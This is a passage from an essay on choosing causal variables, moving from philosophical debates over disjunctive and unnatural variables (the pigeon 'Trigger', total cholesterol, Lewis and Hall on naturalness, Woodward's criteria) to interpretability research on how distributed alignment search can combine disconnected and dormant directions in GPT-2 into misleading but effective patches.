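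Banning all disjunctive variables would solve the problem, but it would also exclude some that the researcher needs to control for, such as "apples or apple products", which covers juice, pie, ice cream and dishes that nobody has invented yet. Hoffmann-Kolss argues that this variable is acceptable because all its alternatives share the causal power to give people with the allergy a rash. The alternatives in "eating an apple or not taking a painkiller" presumably share no such power. She proposes that an intervention must be independent of a disjunctive variable only if the variable's alternatives share a power relevant to the effect. This excludes only disjunctions whose alternatives have overly disparate powers, and she openly presents it as metaphysical input that interventionism needs.

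The remedy deals with Z, but its implications for Trigger are less clear. Red, tickling and food can all make this pigeon peck, so they share a power if effects alone distinguish powers. If the route also matters, they don't share one, since red works through the eyes, tickling through the skin and food perhaps through smell. The apple case doesn't settle which way of counting powers is right, because apple products have the same effect by the same route.

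### Raising a total

Hoffmann-Kolss connects disparate powers with the more familiar problem of manipulations that have no definite effect. Peter Spirtes and Richard Scheines called these manipulations ambiguous in 2004, and the usual example is total cholesterol. Its two main components are LDL, assumed to promote heart disease, and HDL, assumed to protect against it.

Suppose, for illustration, that the risk of heart disease rises with LDL minus HDL. A patient has an LDL of 130 and an HDL of 50, so the total is 180 and the difference is 80. A doctor could raise the total to 210 by adding 30 to either one. Adding it to LDL increases the difference to 110 and raises the risk, while adding it to HDL reduces the difference to 50 and lowers the risk. Total cholesterol is a disjunctive variable, though its name doesn't show it, because a total of 210 means "LDL 160 and HDL 50, or LDL 130 and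 HDL 80, or…", and these alternatives have different effects.

Dong (2022), in *Well-Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice*, imagines a trial in which patients with medium total cholesterol develop heart disease 20% less often than patients with high total cholesterol. Even if the trial had no confounding and no random error, this result doesn't establish a definite effect of total cholesterol, because the diets could have produced the same totals with different mixtures of HDL and LDL. Statistical adjustment can't fix this. If the researcher holds HDL fixed while changing the total, only LDL can change, so the study becomes one about LDL. Dong proposes explicitly replacing total cholesterol with HDL and LDL as the variables.

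The remedy is not always worthwhile, because ambiguity comes in degrees and a coarse variable may be easier to measure or apply to more cases. Ambiguity also depends on the effect being explained. Total cholesterol could be a good cause of some other outcome on which LDL and HDL act alike. Disagreement between studies does not prove that a variable is ambiguous, since imperfect interventions on a good variable can also produce it.

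### One effect for each value

The cholesterol case suggests a criterion: all ways of realising a value should have the same effect. *Proportionality, Determinate Intervention Effects, and High-Level Causation* states it formally, drawing on causal feature learning, a method that Krzysztof Chalupka and colleagues developed to find the causes of behaviour in data such as the pixels of an image. Let x₁ and x₂ be two detailed states of a system, and let P(Y = y | do(x)) be the probability that the effect Y takes the value y when an intervention puts the system in state x. The two states belong to the same value of the cause variable exactly when

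P(Y = y | do(x₁)) = P(Y = y | do(x₂)) for every y.

For the pigeon, the detailed states might be hues from 0 to 360 degrees. Every red hue leads to pecking with probability 1 and every other hue with probability 0, so the rule produces two groups, red and not red. In general, the rule produces the coarsest variable for which each value has a single definite effect.

The paper uses this to give a reason for preferring red to scarlet. If each value of a variable has one definite effect and some of those effects differ, the same is true of any finer variable that divides those values further or keeps only part of each. So the claim that being red or not makes a difference to pecking entails that being scarlet or cyan does. The second claim does not entail the first, so the claim about red is more informative. This answers the first half of Franklin-Hall's argument without appealing to naturalness.

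It does not answer the second half. Red, tickling and food all make the pigeon peck, so the criterion groups them together. The paper accepts that "red or tickled" is the better variable if tickling is among the possibilities under consideration. In that setting Colour fails the criterion, because "not red" leads to pecking when someone tickles the pigeon and to no pecking otherwise. The paper recovers the usual preference for red by assuming that the original story leaves only the colour open. Checking whether the grouped states have the same effect is thus a good test for variables like total cholesterol, which group states with different effects, but no test at all for variables like Trigger, which group different routes to one effect. A researcher who also recorded activity in the pigeon's visual system could separate red from tickling, but only by adding another effect to the one in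 question.

The criterion can be very strict when applied to a direction in a network. In the earlier patching example with W = (1, 1), the patched activation (2.2, 3.6) and the source activation (3, 3) both have coordinate 4.2 along the direction (0.6, 0.8), but they lead to outputs of 5.8 and 6. Setting this coordinate to 4.2 therefore has no single effect, though the ambiguity is slight by Dong's standard. Only the direction (1, 1) meets the criterion exactly, because the output depends only on the sum. Patching gets a definite result along (0.6, 0.8) because it holds the perpendicular coordinate at its base value, much as a doctor could raise total cholesterol while holding HDL fixed. A language model's output depends on very many coordinates at once, so probably no single direction in it would meet the criterion exactly. A researcher can still check the weaker condition that setting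 a direction to a given value has roughly the same effect on many different base inputs.

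## What would make a causal variable natural

Most of the replies to Trigger relied at some point on the judgement that colour is a real aspect of the pigeon's situation and "exactly one of red and tickling" is not. Such a judgement could be correct because of how the variable is defined, how it relates to other variables, or which parts of the system it describes.

### Properties that make for resemblance

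In *New Work for a Theory of Universals*, Lewis (1983) counts any class of things as a property, however miscellaneous, and having the property just means belonging to the class. Any two things then share infinitely many properties and differ in infinitely many others, whether they are perfect copies or completely unlike. Lewis therefore holds that a small minority of properties are natural. Things that share a natural property resemble one another, and natural properties are the ones that matter to what things can cause. The perfectly natural properties, such as mass and charge, are the ones physicists try to list.

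"Grue" and "golden or wooden" are left off the list because sharing such a property doesn't make things resemble each other. Such properties can still describe the world well. Hall (2011), in *The Large-Scale Joints of the World*, considers a particle with mass 1 and charge 1. Three disjunctive facts together identify it as well as stating its mass and charge would: it has mass 1 or charge 2, it has mass 2 or charge 1, and it has mass 1 or charge 1. Only a particle with mass 1 and charge 1 makes all three true. But two particles don't resemble each other just because both have "mass 1 or charge 2", since one may have it through its mass and the other through its charge.

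This gives Lewis an answer to Goodman's point about vocabulary. Hoffmann-Kolss reports that Lewis and Rae Langton later called a property disjunctive if it is less natural than any of the alternatives it can be divided into. "Eating an apple" is equivalent to "eating an apple with chocolate, or eating an apple without chocolate", but it is more natural than either alternative, so it isn't disjunctive. Similarly, writing "green" as an either-or about grue and bleen doesn't make it disjunctive, whichever words someone learned first.

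Lewis also uses naturalness to limit what can be a cause. Butter melts in a hot pan because molecules in the pan are moving fast. One might describe a second event there, the presence of whatever plays the role of heat, a role that a fluid might play in another possible world. Counting both as causes would add a cause just by adding a description. Lewis denies that the second is a genuine event, because the property behind it is highly disjunctive and depends on what happens elsewhere in the world. By the same reasoning, Trigger would be no cause of the pecking at all, rather than a poor one.

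Few useful variables are perfectly natural, so the account needs degrees of naturalness. In *New Work*, these come from families of related properties. "Metallic" is fairly natural because it has a close-knit family of more basic properties behind it. A year later Lewis proposed a different measure, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Natural/Non-Natural Distinction*. Less natural properties are connected to the perfectly natural ones by "chains of definability", and the longer the chain, the less natural the property. The encyclopedia calls it an entirely open question whether this proposal succeeds.

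### Starting from physics, or from neurons

Defining variables in the vocabulary of physics doesn't seem to separate natural variables from gerrymandered ones in a neural network. The value of the variable "the coordinate along direction v", for example, is physically a pattern of electric charge in memory chips. The same value may sit at a different address on the next run, or in a different number format on another make of chip. A physical definition would have to cover all these cases, so every variable in the network would have an enormous definition, whether or not it was gerrymandered.

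One could start the chains of definition at the neurons instead of the inputs. But in the small "and" network, neuron H1, which mixes the inputs, is then a single basic term, while the first input is 0.94·H1 + 0.34·H2, so the mixture counts as more natural than the input. Starting from the inputs reverses this ranking, much as starting from "grue" reverses the ranking of the colour words. In GPT-2's MLP layer, almost any direction that isn't a single neuron takes 3,072 coefficients to define, so the length of a definition can't distinguish a direction the network uses from one that a search constructed.

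The measure also has problems outside networks. Hall compares being methane with being composed of 26 particles, each a proton, neutron or electron. The 26-particle property has by far the shorter definition, since defining methane in terms of physics requires defining carbon, hydrogen and the covalent bond. But methane molecules have nearly the same shape and size and react in the same way, while most collections of 26 particles are scattered across light years and have nothing interesting in common. Explanatory value also depends on the question. Chemists usually have no reason to distinguish methane containing carbon-12 from methane containing carbon-13, but nuclear chemists do.

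Hall concludes that, above the scale of fundamental physics, naturalness follows from explanation rather than the other way round. Suppose Suzy breaks a window with a rock. To explain this in depth, we describe which variations on her throw would still have broken the window. A rock of a different colour would have, but a much lighter one might not have. The window would also have broken if she had been running up to kick it, but nobody counts this as a variation on the throw. Hall thinks it is backwards to explain this by saying that "throw or preparation to kick" is an unnatural category. Hall's counterexample is a throw that misses the window but is so fast that its sonic boom shatters the glass. An explanation of the original breakage should set this case apart too, even though it is certainly a throw.

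Hall thinks the natural distinctions at larger scales are those in the schemes that best organise what people know about causes, balancing simplicity against informative generalisations. His example is the sequence 1, 1, 1, 2, 3, 2, 1, 3, 5, 4, 2, 5. When it is written in rows of four, the columns show the odd numbers, the powers of two, the Fibonacci numbers and the primes. The new layout makes the sequence intelligible without adding any numbers. Which layouts help depends partly on human minds, but the causal structure being organised does not. Hall suggests studying this in toy systems such as Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules. A neural network is a much larger system of roughly this sort, with known low-level rules but no agreed vocabulary for describing it at larger scales.

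If Hall is right, researchers have to judge from a direction's causal relations whether it belongs in a good explanation of a network's output. They cannot establish that the direction is natural before using it in an explanation.

### Woodward's seven criteria

Woodward's approach to choosing variables focuses on such relations. He recommends criteria because they serve a goal, in this case causal explanation. Rice (2024), in *A Model-Based Approach to the Problem of Variable Choice*, restates them as a list of seven. The table applies these seven criteria to two disjunctive variables and to the grue-like variable Y* = Y − 2X, which is used with X in place of Y.

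| Criterion | Y* | Trigger | Total cholesterol |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. It is clear what would happen if someone manipulated the variable | passes | passes | fails |
| 2. Manipulating it has unambiguous effects on the other variables of interest | passes | passes | fails |
| 3. One can in principle manipulate it independently of the other variables | passes, unless the set also contains Y | passes, unless the set also contains Colour | passes, unless the set also contains both LDL and HDL |
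| 4. The variables satisfy the causal Markov condition | passes | passes | fails if the set includes the patients' diets |
| 5. The causal relationships are as close to deterministic as possible | no verdict | does better than Colour | does worse than LDL and HDL |
| 6. The causal relationships are stable when background conditions change | fails if the link from X to Y can change in strength | passes if its definition includes the conditions | fails |
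| 7. The causal graph accurately represents what depends on what | passes | passes | doubtful |

Y* meets the first two criteria because setting it to 7 while X stays at 1 is a specific intervention with a definite result. Trigger meets them for pecking because all its alternatives make this pigeon peck. Total cholesterol fails both because raising it may raise or lower the risk of heart disease.

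Requiring that variables be independently manipulable rules out redundant sets of variables, but not gerrymandered variables. Nobody can change Y* while holding both X and Y fixed, so the three can't belong to the same set. Nor can anyone switch Trigger off while the target stays red, so Trigger can't be in a set with the target's color. The criterion doesn't determine which variable to drop.

The Markov condition excludes most mixtures of two independent positions, but not Y*. It also implies that once we know a variable's direct causes, more distant causes give no further information about it. Total cholesterol violates this if it is treated as the only direct cause of heart disease, because two patients with the same total but different diets may still differ in risk. Trigger satisfies it, because the presence or absence of a trigger determines whether the pigeon pecks. The fifth criterion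 favours Trigger over Colour for the same reason, since the pigeon may still peck when the target isn't red if someone tickles it. That criterion doesn't apply to X and Y*, because there is no relationship between them that could be more or less deterministic.

When Y is absent from the set, stability is the only criterion that counts against Y*. Suppose the link in Y = 2X + E strengthens, so that Y = 3X + E. Raising X still raises Y, but Y* is now X + E, so the claim that X doesn't affect Y* is no longer true. That claim holds only when the strength of the link is exactly 2. Stability doesn't rule out Trigger, because one can write the background conditions into its definition. Total cholesterol is unstable because its relationship with heart disease changes whenever people's diets do.

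The last criterion isn't enough to choose between sets of variables. A graph with no arrow between X and Y* is accurate, and so is one with an arrow from Trigger to pecking. For total cholesterol, an arrow is accurate only in the weak sense that some ways of changing the total change the risk.

### Parts that can fail separately

None of the seven criteria excludes Trigger, but the pigeon's body gives a reason to divide it. A blindfold stops every shade of red from affecting the pigeon, but it doesn't stop tickling or food. Unlike Colour, Trigger groups states that act through parts of the system that can fail separately.

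Considering a system's parts also strengthens the case against Y*. Suppose a wire carries X's influence to Y, and someone cuts it. Then Y = E, and Y* = E − 2X. Cutting the wire has removed Y's dependence on X and made Y* depend on X. A defender of Y* can accept this, but has to say that the absence of a wire carries X's influence to Y*, which is hard to believe.

Lewis thinks a property has a better claim to be natural if it belongs only to things with sharp boundaries. A cat has such a boundary, where the density and chemical composition of matter change abruptly, but a cat-shaped region of air and dust a few steps behind it does not.

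For a neural network, the equivalent question is which divisions belong to the network and which come from the researcher's choice of coordinates. *Crash Course on Naturalness* (Sider 2024) discusses a similar question about physical space. Physicists ordinarily assume that none of the infinitely many directions in space is special, but that distances are real features of it. Sider explains the difference by arguing that distances can be defined from perfectly natural relations, while no particular direction can. The individual coordinates of the residual stream have no special standing either. But the neurons in an MLP layer do, because the layer's non-linear function acts on each one separately. Rotating the residual stream, which W_out writes to, also leaves W_out's null space unchanged, so whether later layers can respond to movement along a direction in the MLP is a fact about the network.

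But a variable with separate parts isn't always gerrymandered. A pigeon may see red with its left eye or its right, and either eye can fail without the other, but "saw red" is still a good variable. Someone has to judge which separations matter, and Hall's view suggests that this judgment depends on what one wants to explain.

### The case for doing without

Many uses of causal knowledge don't seem to need natural variables. Trigger is a better predictor than Colour of whether the pigeon will peck. An engineer who wants a model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome needs a direction that produces this answer on the relevant sentences, whatever the direction combines. Dong argues that researchers should ask whether to use X as a cause in a certain type of study, rather than whether X is a cause.

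Rice doubts that a variable's success in a model is evidence that it is natural. Scientists choose from the variables that their data and mathematical techniques allow, a constraint he calls the "tyranny of availability". At most, they can say that their variables are the most natural of those available. The same constraint applies to a search over directions, which can only return directions, even if the network is really divided in some other way. Rice also objects that Lewis's account gives practising scientists little help, because it depends on a final physics that nobody has.

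Robert Batterman has tried to defend naturalness without relying on a final physics. According to Rice, Batterman argues that some variables at scales between atoms and everyday objects are natural because of the fluctuation-dissipation theorem in physics. Rice replies that few fields have such a theorem. Biologists use the same averaging techniques where there is little hope of showing that the resulting variables are natural.

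Philosophers also disagree about whether philosophy needs natural properties. Sider finds their usefulness across many problems a more compelling reason to accept them than intuitions about examples. One such problem is how to judge a theory's simplicity. Lewis points out that one can compress any theory into "everything is F" by inventing a predicate F that applies to all and only the things in worlds where the theory is true. To avoid this, he compares theories only when their basic terms name perfectly natural properties. (Simplicity also depended on vocabulary in the case of Y and Y*, so it couldn't be used to choose between them.) *No Work For a Theory of Universals* develops versions of Lewis's accounts of laws, counterfactuals and reference that don't use perfectly natural properties. If these versions work, Sider's argument is much weaker, but researchers still need some way to choose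 their variables.

The argument from prediction and control seems right as long as conditions stay the same. Suppose that in one clinic, diet changes only patients' LDL. Total cholesterol predicts their risk well, and a diet that lowers the total lowers the risk, so a doctor there has no practical need for a better variable. If the doctor moves to a clinic where diet changes only HDL, patients whose total rises by 30 become safer, and the old rule is wrong. The doctor could not have foreseen this from the first clinic's records of total cholesterol, but separate records of LDL and HDL would have shown that only LDL was changing there.

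It is therefore worth requiring causal variables to be natural when people want an explanation or want to apply what they have learned to new conditions. For example, a researcher who claims that a language model represents a name's position along some direction needs this requirement, because the claim has implications for sentences and interventions that were not tested in the search. An engineer who will only patch the same kind of sentence can ignore it.

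## How a search can build a working direction from two parts that do nothing alone

DAS found a direction in GPT-2's MLP layer along which patching weakens the model's preference for the right name, even though copying the layer's whole activation slightly strengthens it. Makelov and colleagues explain how this can happen. A patch along a direction works only if the two inputs have different values along it, since otherwise the patch changes nothing. Moving the activation along the direction must also affect the output. A direction that the network uses to carry a variable has both properties, but a search can also return the sum of two unrelated directions that each supply one of them.

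One part is a disconnected direction. The activation varies along it with the input, but nothing later in the network depends on that variation. The other is a dormant direction. The inputs being compared don't differ along it, but moving the activation along it would change the output. Patching along the disconnected direction changes the activation but not the output, and patching along the dormant direction replaces a value with the same value. Patching along their sum changes the output, because the inputs' difference along the disconnected direction then moves the activation along both directions.

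### Definitions

Take one component of a network, such as an MLP layer, and a subspace U of its activations. Let M(x) be the network's output on input x, and let M(x; U ← u) be its output when a researcher sets the activation's coordinates in U to u and leaves the other coordinates alone. Makelov and colleagues define the two terms as follows:

- U is causally disconnected if M(x; U ← u) = M(x) for every value u.
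- U is dormant if M(x; U ← u) ≈ M(x) for nearly all pairs of task inputs x and y, where u is the value that y produces, but some other value of u changes the output substantially.

Dormancy is relative to a set of inputs. A direction that is dormant on sentences about Mary and John may be active on other text.

Now let n be a disconnected direction and d a dormant one, each of length 1 and at right angles to each other, and patch along v = (n + d)/√2. As before, b is the activation on the base input and a the activation on the source input. Since d·a = d·b, only n contributes to the difference between the projections:

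v·a − v·b = (n·a − n·b)/√2

Patching adds this multiple of v to b. In an MLP layer, the next step is to multiply by W_out, which maps n to zero, so the layer's output becomes

W_out b + ½ (n·a − n·b) W_out d

The patch adds the second term. Its size comes from a difference between the inputs that normally has no effect, and its direction comes from d, along which the inputs don't normally differ.

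### A network with three hidden units

Makelov and colleagues illustrate this with a network that copies its input. It takes a number x, computes three hidden units h = x(1, 0, 1), and outputs y = (0, 2, 1)·h, which equals x. The third unit carries the input to the output. The first unit also equals x, but its output weight is 0, so it is disconnected. The second unit has an output weight of 2 but is 0 for every input, so it is dormant.

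Suppose the base input is 1 and the source input is 5. The activations are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5), and their projections onto v = (1, 1, 0)/√2 are 1/√2 and 5/√2. Patching along v adds (4/√2)v = (2, 2, 0) to the base activation, which gives (3, 2, 1) and an output of 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. In general, patching from a source x′ into a base x produces the activation ((x + x′)/2, (x′ − x)/2, x) and the output (x′ − x) + x = x′. Patching the third unit gives the same output.

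| Patch along | New activation | Output |
|---|---|---|
| the first unit | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| the second unit | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| the first and second units together | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| their sum, (1, 1, 0)/√2 | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |
| their difference, (1, −1, 0)/√2 | (3, −2, 1) | −3 |
| the third unit | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |

The sum and the third unit would both have an IIA of 100%, so someone looking only at outputs could not tell them apart. But patching along the sum leaves the third unit at 1, its value on the base input. The missing 4 comes from setting the second unit to 2, a value that no input produces.

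Patching the first two units together has no effect, although the plane they span contains their sum. The plane also contains their difference, and patching along the difference moves the output just as far the other way, from 1 to −3. The two effects cancel when the whole plane is patched. Makelov and colleagues point out that one can therefore describe the plane either as two parts that do nothing or as two effective parts that normally cancel.

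Giving the two parts equal weight makes the effect as strong as possible. To see why, let v = n cos θ + d sin θ, where θ is the angle between v and n. The projections now differ by (n·a − n·b) cos θ. Patching multiplies this difference by v, whose component along d is sin θ, so the activation moves along d by

(n·a − n·b) sin θ cos θ = ½ (n·a − n·b) sin 2θ

This is largest when θ is 45°, which makes both weights 1/√2. A smaller angle captures more of the difference between the inputs but turns less of it into movement along d. In the toy network, an angle of 30° gives an output of about 4.5 instead of 5. The proof assumes that the inputs have exactly the same value along d, and it doesn't guarantee that the strongest patch is strong enough. If the second unit's output weight were 1 instead of 2, the best mixture would produce an output of 3, halfway to the source's 5.

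### Removing the part that nothing reads

In an MLP layer, it is easy to find out how much of a direction is disconnected, because the activation affects the rest of the network only through W_out. This leads to a test for any direction v that works when patched:

1. Split v into v_null, its projection onto the null space of W_out, and v_row, the remainder, which lies in the row space.
2. Patch along v_row alone, rescaled to length 1, and compare the effect with that of patching along v.
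3. Compare how widely the task's inputs are spread along v_null and along v_row.

If v_row works about as well as v, the direction doesn't depend on a disconnected part. If most of the effect disappears, and the inputs differ much more along v_null than along v_row, the patch mainly used differences that W_out removes.

The test requires a layer with many outputs. The toy network has only one output, so the row space of (0, 2, 1) is a single line. Patching along that line always gives x′, whatever the starting direction. In GPT-2 small, the row space has up to 768 dimensions, and v_row is one direction in it.

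### The test on name position

Makelov and colleagues applied this test to the direction DAS had found in MLP layer 8 of GPT-2 small, using a few hundred pairs of sentences.

Their main measure uses logits, the raw scores that a model gives to possible next words. Let D be the logit of the right name minus the logit of the repeated name. D is the natural logarithm of the odds that the model gives to the right name over the repeated one, and it averages about 3.5 in this task, which means odds of 33 to 1. The fractional logit difference decrease (FLDD) is the share of D that a patch removes:

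FLDD = 1 − D(after the patch) / D(before the patch)

At an FLDD of 100% the two names are tied, and a negative FLDD means the patch raised the odds of the right name over the wrong one. For a sentence with D = 3.5, an FLDD of 46.7% means the patch lowered D to about 1.9, which is odds of between 6 and 7 to 1 in favor of the right name.

| Patch in MLP layer 8 | Average FLDD | Choices reversed |
|---|---|---|
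| trained direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| its row-space part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| its null-space part | 0% | 0% |
| whole activation | −8% | 0% |
| trained 100-dimensional subspace | 62% | 13% |
| the same subspace with its parts separated | 17% | 2% |

Removing the null-space part of the trained direction reduced its effect by more than two thirds, even though patching along the null-space part alone can't have any effect. The two name orders were also much further apart along the null-space part than along the row-space part.

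The row-space part is only roughly dormant, since it has an effect of 13.5% by itself. The row-space part of the trained direction has a length of about 0.75. If the effect of a patch is proportional to its size, differences between the inputs along this part account for 0.75² × 13.5, or about 8, of the trained direction's 46.7 percentage points. Differences along the null-space part account for the other 39.

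The lengths of the two parts also fit the proof about equal weights, which predicts 0.71 for each. The null-space part measured about 0.65 and the row-space part about 0.75. For a random direction, the lengths would typically be about 0.87 and 0.5, because the null space has three quarters of the dimensions.

Makelov and colleagues also measured what the MLP layer adds to the residual stream along the direction that most strongly shifts the name movers' attention from one name to the other. Without a patch, this output hardly depended on the order of the names. After the patch, it depended on the order strongly and in the opposite way. The patch therefore made the layer send the name movers a signal that it doesn't normally send.

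The researchers also tested whether the layer represents name position in a larger subspace that a single direction captures badly. They trained a 100-dimensional subspace in the same layer, which reached an FLDD of 62%. They then split each of its 100 axes into a null-space part and a row-space part, and patched the 200-dimensional subspace that these parts span. This had an effect of only 17%, even though the larger subspace contains the original one. Similarly, in the toy network, patching the first two units together does nothing, although patching along their sum works. For comparison, the researchers split a trained subspace of the residual stream in a similar way, and its effect hardly changed (190% before and 200% after).

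Overfitting doesn't seem to explain the result either, since all these scores come from names and sentence patterns that the search had not seen. The search did overfit when the researchers trained on sentences with only two names, scoring much higher on the training sentences than on new ones. Even then, directions from layers far from the relevant attention heads had only weak effects.

### Random weights

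If this explanation is right, it shouldn't matter what the MLP layer has learned. Its hidden activation only needs to preserve some difference between the inputs, and the layer only needs to be able to write in the direction that the name movers read. A layer with random weights should be able to do both.

Makelov and colleagues tested this with an MLP layer that had random weights and biases, scaled so that its outputs were about as large as those of the real layer 8. Replacing the real layer might have made the model produce nonsense, so they kept it and ran the random layer alongside it. They trained a direction in the random layer's activation and added only the change that patching caused in the random layer's output to the real layer's output. This direction reduced the model's preference for the right name more than the direction from the real layer did.

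DAS succeeds equally well when layer 8 has learned nothing, so its success there is not evidence that the layer learned to represent name position. That success depends on the layer lying between the heads that write the position signal and the heads that read it. The control doesn't rule out a role for the real layer in the task, but evidence for one has to come from elsewhere.

### Changing a fact, and editing the weights

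The second experiment used GPT-2 XL, a larger model with 1.5 billion parameters. Makelov and colleagues chose 40 pairs of facts that the model recalled correctly, covering eight relations, such as where a landmark is. They trained a direction for each pair at each of many layers to make the model give the other fact's answer. Each direction was in the MLP activation at the last token of the subject, for example the end of "Eiffel Tower".

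These directions often changed the answer where whole-state patching did not, but the effect disappeared when the researchers patched only the row-space part. The difference between the two subjects' activations had a cosine similarity of about 0.9 with the null-space part, where 1 means the same direction, but only about 0.4 with the row-space part. The pattern is clearer here than in the name task, but the experiment is weaker because the researchers trained and tested each direction on a single pair of facts. *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) criticises this design because such a direction would probably not work for any other fact.

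The result helps explain a puzzle about editing facts. In 2022, Kevin Meng and colleagues introduced ROME, a method that changes a fact by adding a rank-one matrix pqᵀ to W_out, where p and q are vectors. On an activation h, the edited layer adds (q·h)p to its usual output. Peter Hase and colleagues later found that these edits work even in layers that don't seem to store the fact.

Any patch along a direction has a matching rank-one edit to the output weights. Patching from a into b along v adds (v·a − v·b) W_out v to the layer's output. Let p be this vector and q any vector with q·b = 1. Adding pqᵀ to W_out then changes the output on the activation b by the same amount. In the toy network, patching from 5 into 1 along the sum adds 4 to the output. With p = 4 and q = (1, 0, 0), the edit changes the output weights from (0, 2, 1) to (4, 2, 1), which connects the first unit to the output. On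 the input 1, the edited network outputs 5, as it does after the patch. But the edit is permanent and affects other inputs, so the network now outputs 10 on the input 2. In GPT-2 XL, Makelov and colleagues chose q to disturb other activations as little as possible, and these edits changed facts about as often as the patches did.

They also worked in reverse, starting from ROME edits. For each edit, they looked for an intervention along a single direction with nearly the same effect, and found close matches in layers 20 to 35. They measured success with a rewrite score, which is 1 if the new answer's probability rises to 1 and 0 if it doesn't change. Without the null-space part of the direction, every rewrite score was below 0.001.

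ROME can therefore work by opening a dormant route through a layer, whether or not the layer stores the fact. Makelov and colleagues don't count this against ROME as an editing method, since an edit is supposed to change the model. But a successful edit doesn't show that the fact was stored in that layer.

### Why the effect should be common

These are results from 2023 about two tasks and two models released in 2019. To support the broader claim that the effect is common, Makelov and colleagues give an argument. Suppose that one component of a transformer writes a two-valued feature into the residual stream, such as which name came first, and that a later component reads it. Between them is an MLP layer that the model doesn't use for the task. The argument makes four assumptions:

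1. Throughout this stretch of the residual stream, a single direction r separates the inputs by the feature, and moving the stream along r changes the output as changing the feature would.
2. W_out has full rank, so the MLP layer can write in any direction of the residual stream.
3. The layer's hidden activation still separates the inputs by the feature, along some direction in the null space of W_out.
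4. Because the model doesn't use the layer for this task, the layer writes little or nothing about the feature along r.

The second assumption implies that there is a direction d in the layer's activation with W_out d = r. The first implies that moving along d changes the output, and the fourth implies that d is approximately dormant. The third implies that there is also a disconnected direction, which a search can combine with d.

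The second assumption is easy to check, and it holds in GPT-2 small. The third is less obvious, because the layer's non-linear function compresses many numbers towards zero and could destroy the information. To measure how well the geometry of the activations is preserved, Makelov and colleagues used inner products to compare differences between activations before and after applying this function and projecting onto the null space. In every layer except the first, a straight-line relation explained roughly 80% or more of the variation. They prove that if the relation were exact, with a positive slope and no offset, any two groups that a flat boundary could separate before these steps could still be separated by one afterwards.

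A second experiment tested whether the hidden activation preserves arbitrary information. The researchers added or subtracted a small amount of a random direction in the residual stream, then trained a simple classifier to tell which from the MLP's hidden activations. The classifier was right 83% of the time (guessing would give 50%) when the change was a thousandth of the length of the stream's vector, and 99.6% of the time when it was a tenth. This classifier could use the whole activation, so only the first experiment shows that the information survives in the null space.

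The first and fourth assumptions depend on how models carry out particular tasks. The name task fits them well, and other studies have often found components that communicate across several layers while most MLP layers contribute little. The argument seems convincing for tasks like these, and even Wu and colleagues, who reject the word "illusion", agree that such directions will be common in MLP layers. But the argument gives little indication of how strong the effect will be. Its strength depends on how far apart the inputs are along the disconnected direction, and on how far a given movement along d pushes the residual stream along r.

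It also doesn't carry over directly to the residual stream. In GPT-2 small's residual stream after layer 8, Makelov and colleagues found no direction that leaves every later component unaffected. The stream at a token position also contains everything earlier layers have written there, so no signal at that position can bypass the patch. They therefore recommend searching in the residual stream, where they found a direction for name position that passed further checks.

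Searching there is not completely safe, because a direction doesn't have to be strictly disconnected or dormant to be combined in this way. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model with an extra neuron that records the gender of a sentence's subject and has no outgoing connections. The model also has a direction that controls whether the next verb is singular or plural. Patching along a direction halfway between the two makes it look as if gender controls the verb, so that "the man next to the counter" leads to "is" and "the woman next to the counter" leads to "are". The number direction is active on ordinary sentences, but it has much the same value for these two subjects because both are singular, so the patch works as if the direction were dormant.

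Even without neurons added for this purpose, real models often have directions that separate inputs by features irrelevant to the task. Sutter and colleagues used DAS with linear maps slightly more flexible than rotations, and found working directions made of two parts that do nothing alone in pretrained models on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition tasks.

It is less clear how often searches rely on dormant parts in practice. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) uses the broader term "hidden pathway" for any unit, direction or subcircuit that is inactive on natural activations but affects behaviour under an intervention. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted hidden pathways in four language models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters, then trained DAS on a task where the model must continue with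 "he" or "she". For three of the four types of pathway, between 81% and 100% of the successful patches got more than half of their effect on the choice from the planted pathways. A search is therefore very likely to use a dormant pathway if a convenient one exists.

In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on individual neurons behaving in ways they don't on natural inputs. In Qwen2.5-7B, the figure was about 30% for one kind of search on subject–verb agreement. Liu and Chen had restricted that search to directions outside those most likely to carry the real signal. The low figures are compatible with the argument about MLP layers, because Liu and Chen patched the residual stream rather than the hidden activations of MLP layers, and their check can miss a pathway that changes many neurons while keeping each one within its normal range.

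## Whether such a direction is an illusion or a fact about the network

Makelov and colleagues call a direction of this kind an illusion, because patching along it suggests that a layer carries a variable when the layer does not. Wu and colleagues, most of whom had helped to develop DAS, reject the term. They accept the algebra but see it as "a simple fact about the geometry of representations", the kind of fact an interpretability method ought to find. Atticus Geiger is an author of both their reply and the shorter version that Makelov and colleagues published at a conference in 2024, which keeps the word "illusion". Both sides agree that the patch changes the output but disagree about what this reveals about the network when nobody is patching it.

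### Does the good direction pass the test?

The reply begins with the toy network, where patching along the sum of the first two hidden units works as well as patching the third, which carries the input. Wu and colleagues removed the null-space part from the third unit, the direction that is supposed to be faithful. With output weights of (0, 2, 1), it splits into

(0, 0, 1) = (0, −0.4, 0.8) + (0, 0.4, 0.2)

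where the first part lies in the null space and the second in the row space. Patching from an input of 5 into an input of 1 along the second part gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5. The output moves by 0.8 instead of 4, so only 20% of the effect remains, and the good direction seems to be an illusion too.

This result depends on the length of the remainder. The vector (0, 0.4, 0.2) has a length of about 0.45, and the effect of a patch scales with the square of that length, which is 0.2. But Makelov and colleagues define their test as patching along the remainder's line, which amounts to rescaling the remainder to length 1. The loss then disappears, although Wu and colleagues, who mention the rescaling in a footnote, expect it to make the loss even larger. Their formula for the loss multiplies a term from the null-space part by a term from the row-space part, and rescaling both parts raises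 the product from 0.8 to 2 per unit of difference between the inputs. But the product equals the loss only when the two parts add up to the original direction, and after rescaling they don't.

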